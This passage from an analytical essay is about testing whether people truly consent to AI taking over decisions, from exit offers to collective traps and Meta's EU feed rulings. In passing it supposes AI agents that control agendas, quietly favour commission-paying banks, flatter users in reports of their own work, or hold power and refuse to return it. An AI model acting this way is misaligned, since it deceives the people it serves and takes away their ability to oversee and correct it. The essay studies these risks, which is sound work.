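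Independent information has more effect, as the shopping experiment shows. After buyers learned one fact from someone other than the chatbot, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by more than a point, with no need to wait for them to change as people. This works best when there is a fact to learn. Information alone can't settle how much to value a forest, and it may fail to persuade people whose false beliefs are already well defended. For example, some Claude users who thought they were under surveillance had built up accounts in which all evidence confirmed the plot.

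A break from AI can reveal harms that people don't notice while using it. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop for two weeks, the participants' loneliness fell and was still lower two weeks after the break ended. But the lasting changes in X users' opinions suggest that a break doesn't return people to how they were before. In the advice model, the effect of a break depends on how fast reliance fades. Two weeks would roughly halve reliance if it fades by 5 percent a day, but would have no effect if it doesn't fade. A break also wouldn't undo what someone has already done on the AI's advice, such as ending a relationship.

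So no single date is right for an exit offer. Someone who answers early still has their old preferences but doesn't know how things will turn out, while someone who answers late knows more but may have come to want what the AI provides. Staying both times is better evidence of agreement than either answer alone, though Bob would be a counterexample if he started watching out of curiosity. If the answers differ because the person has learned something true and relevant, the later one deserves more weight, but if only their tastes have changed, neither is obviously the real one.

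## When one person cannot leave alone

Someone can dislike an arrangement, understand exactly what it does to them, and still turn down every offer to leave on their own, because that would make them worse off. Revealing this requires an offer in which everyone leaves together. Asking them at another time or giving them more information won't be enough.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

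*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made both kinds of offer to more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students carried on as usual. They then asked the same question, but told students that all the other participants at their university would be asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate at once. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

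| Offer, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leave when others have been asked to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row shows that TikTok users would on average pay for the app to disappear from campus, even though the first row alone suggests that the same users get an average benefit of $55 from it every four weeks. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

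If the average user's well-being is set at zero when nobody on campus has TikTok, the averages imply that using it along with everyone else is worth −24 dollars (*A* in the earlier rule). Being without it while others use it is worth another 55 dollars less, or −79 (*S*), so the average user stays even if leaving is free. An ordinary exit offer compares only these two values, so it can't show that both are worse than nobody on campus having TikTok.

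Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. People who didn't use the platforms wanted even more to be rid of them, and 83 percent of those without TikTok would have paid for a campus-wide break. A company can therefore gain users by making life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of TikTok hiding comments from people without an account.

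Only 46 percent of the students who used Instagram put a negative value on having it on campus, so a vote among users might have kept it even though the average user would have paid to remove it. Students who said they would prefer a world without a platform also tended to value a campus-wide break from it more highly. But about 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on it, while only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have liked a month off for the whole campus without wanting TikTok gone for good. College students may also worry more than older people about missing out.

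### Parents, firms and states

Parents face similar pressure over AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. The parents would pay over 60 percent more if 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20 percent did. Yet 44 percent would have preferred no students to use AI. Among parents who had read that unrestricted AI use lowered students' later test scores, that share rose to 57 percent, but they would still pay about as much for the subscription.

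Parents might have taken AI's popularity as a sign of quality. The researchers checked this in a later experiment by telling some parents that 40 percent of teenagers used AI and others that 80 percent did. The two groups had similar opinions of AI's quality, which makes social pressure the likelier explanation, though not the only one. When parents who let their child use AI explained why they still wanted a ban, no reason was more common than the risk of falling behind, but only about a fifth mentioned it.

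The researchers think that firms and countries adopt AI under the same pressure, but their experiments didn't test this. An invented example shows how it could work. Two banks can each have either people or an AI decide who gets a loan, and their choices determine each bank's yearly profit in millions of dollars:

| This bank's choice | If the other bank uses people | If the other bank uses AI |
|---|---|---|
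| People decide | 10 | 4 |
| AI decides | 13 | 8 |

AI is more profitable whatever the other bank does, so both adopt it and earn 8 million each. A bank that took the decisions back alone would lose 4 million a year, but it would pay up to 2 million for both to go back. If a regulator offered either bank a free exit, it would refuse, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the bank was happy with the outcome.

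But the banks' shared wish to go back doesn't show that going back would be good. Their profits may have fallen because AI made lending cheaper and competition passed the savings on to borrowers. In that case, two banks that agreed to give up the cheaper method would be acting like a cartel. The researchers asked students about a change that mostly affected students, but a joint offer to the banks would also need to include borrowers, who might want lower interest rates or a person to hear their case.

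States have an even stronger reason not to leave alone, because a country that falls behind a rival may lose a war. *AI as Strategist* reports informal experiments with AI models as strategists. They suggest a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day and human decision-makers may become helpless observers. The evidence is anecdotal, but a government that insisted on discussing every move would soon be days behind. Both sides might prefer a slower contest, but each would have to check that the other had really slowed down. That is much harder than checking whether a TikTok account is active, because it's difficult to tell a general who makes decisions from one who signs whatever the AI recommends.

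### Measuring a group's loss of control

Before people can take decisions back together, they have to notice that they have lost them. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using the mathematics of group decisions. Their main concept is a decisive coalition, a group that can settle a matter if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

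Suppose five people run a pension fund by majority vote. Any three of them can decide a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. Moon and Boudreaux use the term "human disenfranchisement" for people losing their place in decisions. For example, if the fund automates much of its work and shrinks the board to three, two people are enough to decide.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If they take three of the five seats, one of the ten minimal coalitions consists entirely of AIs and none consists entirely of people. If the three AIs are copies of the same model and always vote together, the two people can never change a result. Counting formal votes would not show this, because nine of the ten formally possible coalitions include a person.

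AI can also control a decision without a vote, by shaping which options people see. Suppose a board of three people must invest in forests, roads or bonds, and ranks them as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Forests | Roads | Bonds |
| Ben | Roads | Bonds | Forests |
| Carla | Bonds | Forests | Roads |

A board prefers forests to roads by two votes to one, roads to bonds, and bonds to forests. If an AI chooses which two of the three options go to a vote, it decides the winner, even though the board votes freely. Offering to give the board its vote back would be pointless, because the board never gave it up. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the most subtle of the three mechanisms, since people may not know that the missing options exist.

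Human advisers have always shaped what their bosses see, so agenda control isn't new. It matters a great deal whether the board can add its own options and whether anyone independent can check what the AI left out.

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition settles everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover if AIs held all the power. The AIs would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AI might be so embedded in institutions that removing it would be very costly. Governments could pay for the removal and retrain people, but no exit offer would be possible if the AIs wouldn't allow one.

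Boudreaux says the researchers are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

The override rate is hard to interpret alone because it falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop reading. If an AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, careful reviewers will override it about a tenth as often. An auditor would need to know how many of the AI's mistakes people miss. Results for one model may also be a poor guide to a particular office, since the same AI could advise a careful committee in one place and replace it in another.

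Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. We would learn more about an exit offer from this check than from the override rate, because an organisation that can't restore human decisions can't really accept the offer.

### When AI hands decisions back

An AI might itself choose to return decisions to people, for example if a government gave it control during an emergency that has since passed. It might also conclude that people would never have agreed to the handover if they had understood it, or that conditions have changed so much that it can no longer rely on its own judgement. Somebody has to be there to take the decisions back, which is a good reason to keep parliaments, courts and ministries running even if they seem to have little left to do.

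Keeping these institutions running may not be enough, because they can lose their competence while still operating. A central bank's committee might meet every month for 15 years to approve the interest rate an AI recommends. Its members might be good at questioning a recommendation, but none of them would have had to produce one or take responsibility for it in a crisis. Individuals lose skills with disuse, and institutions also lose the people who had them. If the bank starts with economists who have done the work unaided, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, only about a fifth will be left after 15 years. The better the AI performs, the less anyone will notice the loss, and the more training people for the job will look like a waste of money.

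*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights and the option to replace the AI. The imaginary central bank formally has the right to decide, but it would struggle to replace the AI's work.

Competition also makes this ability hard to preserve. If one of the two banks in the earlier example keeps a team of loan officers in practice and the other doesn't, the first has higher costs every year. Each might be willing to pay for a team if the other had to pay for one too. Moon and Boudreaux propose that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. A rule like this that applied to all competitors could keep people in practice without putting any one firm at a disadvantage.

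### Trust and decisions

Even an institution that takes its decisions back may still rely on an AI not to harm it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to seriously harm them, although it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the choices in practice, even if a person formally approves them.

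A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program is trusting it not to hide a security flaw in the code. If the programmer also accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd, they have handed over the decisions too. Similarly, a bank could take back its lending decisions and still depend on an AI that runs its security systems. A test of whether the bank wants to be independent of AI would have to offer it a way out of using AI for both lending and security.

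Kokotajlo compares a person who hands decisions to AI with a child king who trusts his vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. The king can overrule the vizier whenever he likes, so in effect he has a permanent, costless exit offer. If he never uses it, it has no effect on how the kingdom is run.

Kokotajlo tentatively expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, after human approval has begun to do more harm than good. A commenter disputed this distinction, objecting that a company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, yet we don't usually say that its shareholders have handed over trust. Firms handle that risk with oversight and by spreading power among many people, which might also work with AIs.

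### The case for handing over control

The discussion so far assumes that people should want to keep the ability to take back control, and perhaps to use it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that using it could be a grave mistake because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI, one that reliably acts in people's interests, could do better in all three respects. It could even increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen.

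Refusing such an AI would do harm. Suppose an AI could allocate donated organs in a way that saved 200 more lives a year than the present system. A health ministry that kept the decision in human hands would have to justify those 200 deaths a year. Doubts about the AI might be a good reason, but the principle that people should decide would not be enough. Collective traps can also keep people in charge. Every hospital might require a doctor to approve each routine scan because the first to drop the rule would risk a lawsuit, even if all of them would prefer to drop it together.

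*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader case for handing over decisions. It argues that developers could build AIs to be more compassionate and honourable than evolution made us, and that AIs could also understand problems people can't and respond to threats faster than any human could. The essay recommends waiting until AIs are aligned, capable at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough for the job, and have a record of good decisions when less was at stake.

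The essay also compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters let others decide for them. This is a fair reply to the claim that all delegation is a loss of freedom. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election without the representatives' permission, and none of the essay's six conditions requires that people be able to dismiss the AIs.

Davidson also thinks we can deal with gradual problems as they appear. If an AI or a small group seized power suddenly, it might be too late to respond. But people would have years to study a slow loss of influence, with powerful AI to help them. They would also have the resources to respond, because even if human labour became worthless, they would still own capital and could tax whatever AIs earned.

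Davidson doubts that competition would stop them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward cooperation and punish cheating. In the example of the two banks, if one breaks an agreement to use people, it earns 13 million instead of 10 million for a year. If the other then returns to AI for good, both earn 8 million a year from then on. The bank that cheated gains 3 million once but loses 2 million in each later year, so by the second of those years it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would also know what was at stake. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies would all let themselves become powerless. If alignment is solved, he thinks this outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among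 humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This should reassure the leaders more than everyone else. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small elite keeps control. In that case, humanity as a whole could still take decisions back from AI, but most people would have no say in whether it did.

### Would people respond in time?

Kulveit and colleagues think people may not be able to coordinate a response, because they would have to work through institutions that AI is already changing. In a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they consider using the state and culture to protect people's economic power. But companies with an economic reason to replace workers also have a reason to get governments and the public to accept it. A government might not recognise the problem until it depended on those companies for most of its tax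 revenue.

In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer controlled. His example was Britain, which still collects taxes in the king's name although the king has little say over them. Another commenter pointed out that the British kings' loss of power was obvious at the time, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Davidson also wondered why officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals.

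The disagreement is partly about speed, as a simple model with invented figures shows. Suppose people hold 80 percent of the influence over society and need half of all influence to reverse course. At first only 20 percent of them see a problem, but this share rises by 10 points a year. The influence available for a response after *t* years is then

(0.8 − *rt*) × (0.2 + 0.1*t*),

where *r* is the influence people lose each year, and the second bracket stops growing once it reaches 1. If they lose 2 points a year, they have enough influence to act in the sixth year. If they lose 5 points a year, the available influence peaks at about 40 percent in the seventh year and then declines. By the eighth year everyone sees the problem, and it is too late to fix it.

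Davidson could reply that AI would help people see the problem sooner, making the second bracket grow faster, but Kulveit could answer that AI also shapes culture and so affects whether people see a problem at all. Nobody has measured either speed.

A gradual process can also have a tipping point. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. An AI that gives good personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so each person may benefit while shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the community's knowledge has a critical threshold. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be cautious about waiting until the harm is obvious.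 One person who went back to working things out alone would take on all the extra effort and barely change what everyone else knows.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In one version, people prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop offering truthful ones and convince themselves that they haven't. Without truthful AI, nobody gets a clear warning. In another, countries want to cooperate but can't verify each other's AI systems. To check that a rival's AI would keep an agreement, a country's AI would need to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets.

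Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such an extreme outcome unlikely. The verification problem could arise well before that. Two governments might both prefer to return military decisions to people, yet each might refuse to go first because it couldn't confirm that the other had followed.

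## How to design an exit offer that tells the explanations apart

Consent would be easier to test among households than among governments that can't inspect each other's AI systems, because researchers can make different offers to different people and count how many leave. The example here is people whose AI agent runs their household finances, which includes paying bills, moving savings, renewing insurance and changing providers. Nobody appears to have run a full test of this kind on them, so every number about these households is invented. The test's design comes largely from Allcott and colleagues, who made several kinds of offer to Google users.

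### Four offers to leave

Researchers recruit 5,000 adults who manage their own money and test how well each can budget and compare contracts. They randomly assign 4,000 to use the agent for two years, while the other 1,000 keep deciding for themselves. After the two years, the researchers randomly divide the agent's users into four groups of 1,000.

One group has only a standing right to leave. A button in the settings returns every decision to the user immediately and free of charge, but nobody mentions it.

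Users in the active choice group see a screen where they choose who decides from now on, themselves or the agent. They can't skip the choice, neither option is preselected, and the software makes any change for them.

The trial group is offered $100 to run their own finances for a month. They then see the same screen, with no money attached to either answer. The retraining group gets the same offer plus evening classes in budgeting, comparing contracts and spotting bad deals. People who turn down the $100 still see the screen.

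Six months after the offers, the researchers count who is deciding for themselves.

| Offer | People who leave, out of 1,000 | Increase on the row above | Likeliest reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing right | 20 | | |
| Active choice | 50 | 30 | Less inertia |
| Paid month, then active choice | 180 | 130 | Less inexperience |
| Paid month with retraining, then active choice | 300 | 120 | Recovered skill |

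An AI agent company could truthfully advertise that 98 percent of users with a free right to leave stayed, but the results from the other groups show that this figure means little.

The increase of 30 suggests that some people wanted to leave but hadn't noticed the button or got round to pressing it. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 46, so chance probably doesn't explain the increase. The question might also have hinted that people ought to leave, which the researchers could check by varying the wording.

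The increase of 130 suggests that people had misjudged what it would be like to run their own finances. But a month of doing so could also change what they want, for instance by making them proud of managing alone. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could ask people beforehand how many hours they expect to spend and how much money they expect to lose. During the trial, the agent could silently record what it would have done, because people's own impressions may not correct their mistakes. METR's programmers, for example, misjudged their own speed. Someone who expected to spend ten hours and lose $200, but spent four hours and lost $20, had been mistaken. If someone's forecasts were right and they left anyway, the month more likely changed their tastes.

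The increase of 120 suggests that some people had wanted to leave but no longer felt able to. If skill test scores fell during the two years with the agent and recovered after the classes, lost skill is a credible explanation. If scores never fell, the classes taught people something they hadn't known before, or an enthusiastic teacher persuaded them to leave. The increase may understate the importance of lost skill, because a month of practice restores some skill even without classes.

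### The 700 who stay

Suppose 600 people in the retraining group accept the paid month, and everyone who leaves is one of them. The 700 who stay are then the 400 who declined the paid month and 300 who ran their finances for a month, took the classes and gave the job back to the AI.

Those 300 provide the test's best evidence of endorsement. They have recent experience of both arrangements, they have practised, and they answered a question they couldn't overlook. The 400 refusals are harder to interpret. Some of these people may be so happy with the agent that $100 doesn't tempt them, while others may be afraid of missing a mortgage payment. The researchers could promise to cover any late fees and see whether more people accept.

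None of the offers undoes a change in preference. Someone who no longer cares about being in charge of their money could take the classes, do well and still return to the agent, and so could someone who finds household accounts tedious. The offers also don't change what other people do, so they can't show whether people would rather all leave together.

A trial may also fail to reveal a fault in the agent, such as quietly favouring a savings bank that pays it commission. A person could manage their own money for a month without noticing this, particularly if they leave their savings where the agent put them. An independent audit would be more useful than another month of practice.

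### The same choice from the other side

To give the 1,000 people who never had the agent an equal trial of it, the researchers offer them $100 to let it run their finances for a month, with as many hours of instruction as the retraining group had. When they then see the same screen, 450 choose the agent, compared with 700 in the retraining group.

Because people were randomly assigned to start with or without the agent, the gap of 25 percentage points (confidence interval about 21 to 29) measures the effect that the starting point still has after both groups have had their trial.

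If starting with the agent never makes anyone less likely to choose it, the results imply three shares:

- 45 percent would choose the agent from either starting point.
- 30 percent would decide for themselves from either starting point.
- 25 percent would keep whichever arrangement they started with.

Among the 75 percent whose answer doesn't depend on where they started, 60 percent prefer the agent. A policymaker who had to choose a default might find that figure more informative than either 70 or 45 percent, though it doesn't show what would be best for the other 25 percent.

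The gap includes knowledge as well as status quo bias, altered preferences and any skill that the classes failed to restore. Someone who has had the agent for two years has seen it deal with a tax return and perhaps a stolen card, which a newcomer can't see in a month. If a longer trial persuaded more newcomers to choose the agent, knowledge would be the likelier explanation. A gap of zero wouldn't show that both groups judged the agent accurately, because they might come to overrate it equally if it sends flattering reports of its own work.

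Allcott and colleagues also made their offers to existing Bing users, but those people had chosen Bing or accepted it as a default, so they may already have differed from Google users. Random assignment avoids this problem but requires a two-year wait, during which some people in the comparison group will get an agent anyway and some users will cancel theirs. Testing existing users would be quicker and could include the four offers, but it couldn't measure the effect of the starting point.

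### What the numbers assume

The researchers have to count everyone they assigned, including people who refuse the trial or give up halfway. Suppose 600 people in the trial group accept the month of deciding for themselves, and all 180 who leave are among them. Then 30 percent of those who accepted left, compared with 5 percent in the active choice group. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people who accept the month were probably already more willing to leave.

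There is a fair way to estimate the effect on people who accept. If the offer changes nothing for those who refuse it, all the extra departures must come from the 600, and the effect on them is

(180 − 50) / 600 ≈ 22 percentage points.

Across the whole group it is 13 points. Both figures can be useful, but only the smaller one describes what would happen if everyone got the offer. Dropout is less of a problem than in the programming studies, because researchers can see from the agent's records who is in charge even if someone stops answering surveys.

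The table also assumes that the order in which the researchers remove obstacles doesn't matter, but it usually does. A fifth group of users, with the classes but no trial month, would show this:

| | No trial month | Trial month |
|---|---|---|
| No classes | 50 leave | 180 leave |
| Classes | 70 leave | 300 leave |

Here the classes add 20 departures without the trial and 120 with it. The trial adds 130 without the classes and 230 with them. Together they add 250, 100 more than the sum of their separate effects. As with the search engines, some people needed both, so the increases in the original table don't measure separate obstacles.

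The increases are also net figures, because a trial can put some people off leaving. If 30 of the 50 people who would have left after a plain question hate their month of paperwork, they will stay. The total can then reach 180 only if 160 others leave because of the trial.

Finally, a one-month trial may be too short to include a tax return or an insurance renewal. A six-month trial would be a fairer test of the alternative, but fewer people would accept it, and those who did would be less typical. The researchers could randomly offer some people one month and others six, which would at least show how much the length matters.

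### A legal right to another feed

Most people who use an AI system are like the standing-right group, if they have a clear way out at all. The European Union has made one such right law for algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must always offer an option that isn't based on profiling, which is roughly a version without personalisation, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. Article 27 requires that people can reach the control directly and easily, and Article 25 prohibits designs that manipulate their choices.

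The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, arguing that Facebook and Instagram didn't meet these rules. Both apps offered a feed without profiling but returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds about 300 times a month.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice about profiling and to make the option without it easier to reach, or pay €100,000 a day up to a total of €5 million. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that moving between sections of an app isn't a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

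Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. It also appealed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which would have taken almost three years to reach. Meta no longer disputed the breach in that appeal but said it would contest it in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

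The appeal judges were less demanding about design. Bits of Freedom complained that Instagram users might not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" led to another feed. The court thought people would recognise it as the symbol for a drop-down menu. That may be enough for a legal minimum, but in an experiment it would matter how many people opened the menu.

Bits of Freedom also objected that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions. The courts didn't order Meta to restore them, because the group hadn't made a legal claim about this complaint. Such a loss makes it hard to tell why people stay, because it lowers *S*, the value of the alternative in the rule used earlier, even if the cost of switching is zero. Similarly, someone who takes financial decisions back from an agent should still be able to see all their accounts in one place. Otherwise they would lose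 a convenient display as well as the agent's decisions.

It can take months to find out whether an exit works. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes repeated tests of the apps while Meta released the changes in phases and showed different versions to different users. By August the group concluded that Meta appeared to be complying. Official audits may miss problems with an exit. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), the auditors of Facebook and Instagram reported that the control was directly and easily accessible, but the Amsterdam court found that it was not in several parts of both apps. The paper criticises audits for overlooking how people experience these controls. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights organisation, makes a similar complaint about YouTube, calling its option counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

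### How many people use it

No public figures seem to exist on how many Europeans have switched to a feed without profiling. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into questions such as how often people switch. He ends by asking whether people who get more control over their feeds will use it.

Surveys can't tell the explanations apart. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 61 percent of EU citizens wanted feeds based on profiling turned off, according to People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*. But the group campaigns for that change, and people can dislike profiling in principle while enjoying the feeds it produces.

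If Meta randomly chose the 4 percent of users who kept the old interface into March, they could serve as a comparison group. The difference in use between them and everyone else would show how much a lasting, easily found option matters. It wouldn't show how many people would prefer the other feed after a proper trial.

Australia plans to go beyond a standing right. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that parliament voted on 25 November 2026 for a law that lets people choose which feed opens when they sign in, with a 12-month transition. Under the plan in Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms have to notify new and existing users and offer them the choice. This is close to active choice if people have to answer, but if they can swipe the notification away, some will keep their current feed through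 inattention.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warned Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, because posts from companies, brands and publishers take over. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, and that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

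The fall in satisfaction is better evidence for Mosseri's view than the fall in engagement, but its strength depends on how long people had used the chronological feed and whether they had chosen it. Constantin's point about brands also applies to exit offers in general. A company that runs the existing arrangement and designs the alternative can make the alternative unappealing, even unintentionally. People who then stay are choosing between two products of the same company, and a better chronological feed might have kept more of those who tried it.

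### Time to think and a way back

An exit offer could make people wait before they answer, or let them reverse their answer later. Governments already use both methods. Several American states make people wait before they can buy a gun, and cooling-off periods let consumers cancel some large purchases.

There is less evidence on whether either would improve people's answers to an exit offer. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, studied the related question of whether people interfere less with someone's decision if that person has had time to think. A player could open up to 25 boxes, each containing $20, but one box, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings if opened. Someone who opened 12 boxes, for example, had a 52 percent chance of keeping $240. Participants from a representative American sample could limit how many boxes a player might open. Some knew that their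 player would decide immediately, others that the player would wait a day, and others that the player could revise an immediate decision the next day.

The participants expected players to take less risk if they had more time. But they set about the same limits whether the player had a one-day delay, an undo option or neither, and the study was large enough to rule out even small effects. Some participants could impose the delay themselves, and those who did set no more generous limits.

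This experiment suggests that a delay won't settle an argument about consent. An official who thinks people are wrong to leave their finances with an agent may be no more willing to accept their decision after they have waited a day. The experiment doesn't show whether players chose better after a day, since only four of them played.

For household finances, an undo option seems better than a compulsory delay. A delay holds up everyone, including people who decided long ago, while an undo option affects only those who want to use it. It also makes leaving less risky, so more people might try it. The shopping experiment described earlier shows how much we can learn from returns once buyers know the facts.

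However, people have to remember that they can undo a decision. Suppose 60 of the 300 people who left the agent would like it back after three months. If a third of them never think about switching back, roughly the share that Allcott and colleagues estimated for search engines, 20 will keep doing their own accounts when they would rather have the agent. Requiring everyone to choose again after three months would reach most of them. The undo option may also affect how satisfied people feel, since psychologists have studied how being free to change one's mind affects behaviour and attitudes.

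### The cost of asking

A trial takes time from people who were content. Suppose the 600 people in the retraining group who accept the month each spend ten hours on classes and accounts, and an hour is worth $20 to them. The trial then takes up $120,000 worth of their time. It leads 250 more people to leave than active choice does. If each of them is better off by $40 a year, the gain is $10,000 a year, and it would take 12 years to make up for the time spent. The $100 payments compensate the participants, but somebody has to fund them.

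At those figures, putting every user through the trial would be a mistake, but a test on a few thousand people could still be well worth its cost if it led to better rules for an agent with millions of users. A compulsory trial would be worse than a paid one, because the people who most want to keep the agent couldn't refuse. In the search market, Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would be worth only $6 a year to the average user, far less than the same user would lose if Bing became everyone's permanent default.

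Everyone could have the parts of the design that are easier to provide, such as a button that is easy to find, a choice that lasts and a way to return without penalty. It is less clear how often to ask people whether they want to leave. Suppose an app asks contented users every month, and each time 2 percent of those who remain say yes by mistake or to make the question go away. After a year, about 22 percent will have left, unless somebody also asks whether they want to return. A researcher might mistake these departures for signs of suppressed discontent, when the repeated question caused them.

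The Amsterdam court objected to a design that wore people down until they accepted profiling. A regulator that sent monthly reminders to leave could also wear people down until they left. The regulator would probably do better to ask rarely, when people have something new to consider, such as a price rise or an expensive mistake by the agent, and to put the same question to those who have already left.
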